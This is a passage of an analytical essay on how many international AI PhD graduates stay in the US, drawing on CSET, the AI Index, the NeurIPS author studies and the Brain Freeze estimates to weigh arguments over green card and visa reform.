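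The timing also makes the best-known visa changes a less likely explanation for the departures. These graduates answered in the winter of 2025–26, months before DHS issued the four-year rule, and the H-1B fee largely exempted people already in the country. Fear of what might come next may still have led some to leave. Zhang (2026), in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*, notes that some international students had faced deportation. Zhang also quotes Duke University professor Dan Gross, who points out that departures had come close to the 2025 level before and that it will take another year or two of data to be sure.

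Mulvey compares the result with *Before the Exodus?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed young researchers in biomedical laboratories before and after the administration's funding changes. The share who thought they would likely stay in the US fell by 15.8% among citizens and 30.8% among others. According to Zhang, the share of all respondents who expected to leave rose from 7% in October 2024 to 28% in March 2025. These are expectations during a sudden shock, and many of those who expected to leave may never do so.

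Neither study covers AI, and the Computing Research Association's main findings for the same graduating year do not supply the missing data. AI graduates are probably less exposed to cuts in federal research funding, because most go into industry, but they depend on the same visas. If the share of AI graduates leaving had risen in the same proportion as in physics, it would have gone from about 8% to 14–15%, slightly below its 2020 level.

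## What does the figure show about immigration policy and AI competition?

News coverage simplified the AI Index figure. VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021) reported that most AI PhD graduates come from outside the US and that "4 out of 5 stay in the country after graduating". The article left out the graduates whom departments could not locate.

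People who write about immigration policy often cite CSET instead of the AI Index. The two sources are easy to confuse because both figures are a little over 80%, but CSET's is a five-year stay rate and the AI Index's describes the first job. Axios, in *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), reported CSET's result as 80% staying "after graduation", which makes it look like the same measurement.

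Writers have used CSET's numbers both to reassure and to warn. Zwetsloot used them on Good Authority to counter talk of an exodus. Yolanda Gil, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had claimed that international PhD graduates were leaving "in larger numbers than before", partly because of immigration constraints. Axios used the same data to describe an advantage that the US might soon lose. A Foreign Policy article that CSET quotes on its website cited the 91% five-year stay rate for Chinese AI graduates as evidence that China sends the US its best AI scientists and "most of them are not going home".

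### The green card exemption of 2022

A campaign to change the law also used CSET's stay rates. On February 4, 2022, the House of Representatives passed the America COMPETES Act, a large package on technological competition with China. It passed 222 to 210, with one Republican in favor and one Democrat against, according to the American Council on Education's *House Passes America COMPETES Act* (2022).

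Section 80303 of the bill would have exempted people with STEM doctorates, and their spouses and children, from the yearly limits on green cards. It would have covered graduates of qualifying US research universities and holders of equivalent foreign doctorates, according to AAU's *Research Security Provisions Not Enacted in CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2023). The exemption applied to both the worldwide and per-country limits, according to NAFSA's *The America COMPETES Act (H.R. 4521)*. People with master's degrees qualified only if they worked in a critical industry. The bill would also have let applicants for STEM doctoral study say that they hoped to stay in the United States, which student visa rules normally forbid.

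Jack Corrigan of CSET argued for the exemption in *The advantages of foreign STEM students staying in the US*, published in The Hill. He cited the high stay rates CSET reported for Chinese and Indian graduates, but warned that the available data did not yet fully show the effect of green card waits.

The Senate's competition bill had no matching provision. In July the House Rules Committee ruled "out of order" an attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Measure for STEM Workers Adrift After Defense Flop*. Senate leaders then dropped the broad package for a narrower bill on chip manufacturing, as Gilmer and Kreighbaum reported in *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim*.

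Some senior Republicans supported the idea at first, according to The Wire China. But the law firm Norris McLaughlin reports that Senate Democrats offered several versions to Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, and he refused them all, giving a procedural reason. The CHIPS and Science Act became law that August without the exemption.

### Does the US train its rivals' researchers?

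Many of China's leading AI researchers earned their PhDs at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and took "the tacit art of doing research" home, according to The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*. This can be true even if most graduates stay, because a small share of a large group can include many of another country's leading researchers.

Stay rates are evidence against the broader claim that Chinese students usually take their training home. In Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the U.S*, CSET's researchers call that fear "largely unfounded" and say the data better support the Chinese Communist Party's worry about losing talent to other countries. Corrigan writes in The Hill that most of the Chinese and Indian students who graduated before 2006 were US citizens by 2017.

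Those figures predate the worst of the recent tension between the United States and China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed a more select group through that period. Of the 675 authors they sampled from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI research conference, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

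The 87% comes from a sample of 100 people who were all in the US in 2019. It excludes anyone who had already gone home after a doctorate, so it is not a stay rate for graduates. With so few people, chance alone could move the result by six to eight points either way, but a mass return among established researchers would still have shown up.

The ten who went to China include Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best whose weights anyone can download. Another of the ten also founded a startup, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Two of the ten who left for China were founders, a much higher proportion than three of the 87 who stayed. The difference could be chance, but a head count gives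 Yang the same weight as a postdoc who changed laboratories.

But the people who leave are not usually the strongest researchers. Shvadron and colleagues compared the early careers of scientists in all STEM fields and found that those who stayed at least five years had 3.7% more scientific citations per paper and 10.4% more citations in patents. Working in the US may itself have raised their citation counts. A small average difference is also little help in estimating the effect of losing one exceptional founder.

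The staff of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seem at first to be a counterexample to high retention. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 24% of the contributors to its early papers had US ties and that nearly 70% of those contributors now work in China. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covers seven papers with 356 authors, 80 of whom had ever held a US affiliation. Most of those 80 are now in China, and Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave".

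This sample can't show how often US-trained researchers leave, because Johnston and Zegart chose people who had written papers with a Chinese company. Most of the US-trained people in the sample would have returned to China even if 99% of Chinese graduates stayed in America.

The update is better evidence of how little DeepSeek depended on American universities. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 13 had spent five or more years in the US, about the length of a short doctorate. The 80 with US experience were the most cited group, so their contribution may have been larger than their share of the authors. Even if every US graduate had stayed in America, though, DeepSeek would still have had most of its authors.

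### Does high retention secure the American lead?

CSET calls the ability to attract and retain international talent one of America's greatest advantages in AI competition with China. A stay rate measures only retention, since it leaves out people who never came to the US. Zwetsloot (2021) pointed out that China graduates more STEM PhDs than the US, even counting only China's better universities.

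The best data on where researchers work come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40% of the total. They found that 34% worked in the US, down from 46% in 2022, and 41% worked in China, up from 27%.

Two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. People with a first degree from a Chinese university grew from 46% of all authors to 57%, and the share of them working in China grew from 57% to 69%. Multiplying these gives figures close to China's actual shares:

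2022: 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26% of all authors

2025: 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39% of all authors

If the share of Chinese researchers working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 result would have been about 32%. Roughly half the increase therefore came from China producing more researchers and half from more of them working there.

The 69% includes people who returned from abroad as well as those who never left. Ma and Yang think more are staying in China because jobs are easier to find in its AI industry and US visas for Chinese graduate students are harder to get. The small number of returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample fits that explanation, as does the fall in the number of Chinese students in US higher education from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 (Simon, 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*).

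The size of the American decline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang give the US share for 2022 as 42%, which would make the decline eight points instead of twelve. The 2022 study also used a much smaller sample. If American companies now publish less of their best research, a count of conference authors makes the US look weaker than it is. Google was the leading institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which could reflect a real shift or more secrecy at Google.

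The US also still attracts far more researchers than it loses. Ma and Yang count a net gain of 2,145 for the US in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. They give the US a "retention rate" of 89%, but this seems to be the share of people with American first degrees who work in the US, so it should not be compared with the 81.8%.

Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), by Zegart and Johnston, assesses how well the US develops, attracts and retains STEM talent, and warns that its advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. A high stay rate is compatible with that warning, as a simple example shows. Suppose that everyone who starts a doctorate finishes it:

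| International students who enter | Stay rate | Graduates who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 82 |
| 85 | 82% | 70 |
| 67 | 82% | 55 |
| 67 | 90% | 60 |

In the last row, the stay rate is eight points higher, but the US has 22 fewer researchers. Even if all 67 graduates stayed, it would have 15 fewer. The second row uses the 15% fall in new doctoral students that the Computing Research Association found in a fixed group of departments in 2025. That figure includes Americans, so the fall among international students may differ. Any effect on the number of graduates will take about five years to appear, and it may never appear in the stay rate.

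In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) estimated how a lasting one-third fall in foreign STEM graduates would affect the whole American workforce. Foreign-born people with US doctorates hold 34.6% of the STEM jobs done by PhDs. If past retention rates continued, a third fewer graduates would eventually reduce the number of STEM workers with PhDs by about 11.5%, and the number of STEM workers at all degree levels by 6.2%.

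It is unclear whether a one-third fall is likely. Clemens and colleagues assumed that the government would end duration of status and OPT and favor senior workers for H-1B visas, but a court has since struck down the rule ending duration of status. They cite a survey of 611 prospective students, whose average stated likelihood of enrolling in the US dropped from 67% to 48% if OPT ended. Recruitment platforms distributed the survey, so the respondents were not a random sample.

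Clemens and colleagues also calculate that ending OPT could cause about the same long-term loss even if just as many students came. They assume that half the graduates who now find a visa sponsor during OPT could find one without it. The stay rate would fall in that case, so it would be a good warning sign, but it would not be one if students stopped coming instead.

The study's estimate of economic damage, $240 billion to $481 billion a year after a decade, is more speculative. It applies results from American cities between 1990 and 2010 to the whole country. Two of the three authors also work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for more skilled immigration.

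### Is everyone who leaves lost to the US?

Critics often complain that American taxpayers pay to train other countries' scientists. To test this, Shvadron and colleagues examined who uses the research of scientists who leave. Patents cite earlier work, including scientific papers, so the researchers measured which countries' patent owners cited each scientist's papers before and after the move.

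American patent owners made about 70% of the worldwide patent citations to papers that these scientists published before leaving, and about 50% of the citations to papers they published afterward. The share made by owners in the destination country rose from about 2% to 10%. The destination country therefore gained about 8 of the 20 percentage points that the US lost, and third countries gained the other 12.

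So when a scientist emigrates, the US loses some of the benefit of their work, but much less than all of it. The 50% is also the American share of patent citations to foreign science in general. To American industry, a scientist who leaves becomes much like any other foreign scientist, and American industry already uses foreign scientists' published work heavily.

These results cover all STEM fields, and patents are a poor guide to some of what matters in AI. A researcher who knows how to train a large model can take that skill to a competitor without publishing or patenting anything. But companies can also benefit from the work of someone who has left without citing it in a patent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open models, so some of Yang's work in Beijing helps American companies even as Moonshot competes with others. Where graduates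 go also matters, and most of the AI graduates who left in CSET's study went to US allies and partners.

### Does high retention call for easier immigration?

Immigration reformers treat the stay rate as a measure of what the US gains by admitting foreign students. In its 2019 study, CSET warned that without serious changes to immigration policy the US could lose "a vital asset", because other countries were spending more on AI and becoming more open to foreign researchers. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites CSET's figures and argues that "stay rates should be higher". Its eleven proposals include using more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but the government never issued, and adding AI jobs to the list of shortage occupations that get faster processing.

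The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, wants a special H-1B category for AI researchers. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* describes the contest for talent as largely zero-sum, since every Chinese researcher who moves to America is one fewer for China. Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, also favors openness but rejects that reasoning. Simon sees the competition as one between whole research systems and argues that policies meant to deny talent to China can damage the American system.

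The same high rate can also support the opposite conclusion, that the present rules may already work well enough, since about four in five graduates stay under them. To choose between these views, we need to know how many more people would stay if the rules changed, which a stay rate alone doesn't measure.

Kahn and MacGarvie's research on the green card queue suggests that removing the longest waits would raise the average stay rate by roughly four or five percentage points. That would keep about 500 more people a year in the United States, in classes the size of those of 2000–2015. The House exemption might do more now, because the wait for Indians is far longer than it was a decade or more ago, at 12 years by Clemens and colleagues' estimate.

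Reform could also help people who would have stayed anyway, and the stay rate would not measure that benefit. A graduate waiting for a green card counts as a stayer but can't easily change employers or start a company. The Institute for Progress cites research suggesting that long waits push foreign scientists toward universities, which are exempt from the H-1B cap.

Many opponents of easier immigration do not dispute the 81.8% stay rate but want it lower. Clemens and colleagues quote Joseph Edlow, the director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, saying that policy should make it "abundantly difficult" for foreign students to expect to remain after their visas end. Edlow has also argued that work permits for foreign graduates depress wages, and he told the Senate in 2025 that he would end OPT.

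High retention doesn't resolve the security objection either, because data on where graduates live doesn't show how often theft occurs or what prevents it. Someone who stays may have access to sensitive research for longer than someone who goes home, and Axios notes that some Chinese programs let scientists hold positions in both countries at once. Corrigan accepts that research security is a real concern but argues for scrutinizing specific ties, because blanket rules against one nationality would probably do more harm than good. ITIF likewise calls for better security measures instead of excluding Chinese researchers.

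Reformers respond to concerns about competition with Americans by saying there are too few domestic candidates. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand for STEM* (2025) describes a growing shortage of citizens and permanent residents in STEM careers. Clemens and colleagues review studies of whether foreign students displace American ones and find no systematic effect nationally. Tuition from foreign students can even pay for more university places.

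However, several of the studies that Clemens and colleagues review found displacement at the most selective research universities. Clemens and colleagues give these findings little weight because the total number of places in the country is not fixed. Displacement may matter more in AI, where a few leading universities train many of the best-known researchers. But most of that evidence doesn't concern AI doctorates, and the number of doctoral places depends heavily on research funding.
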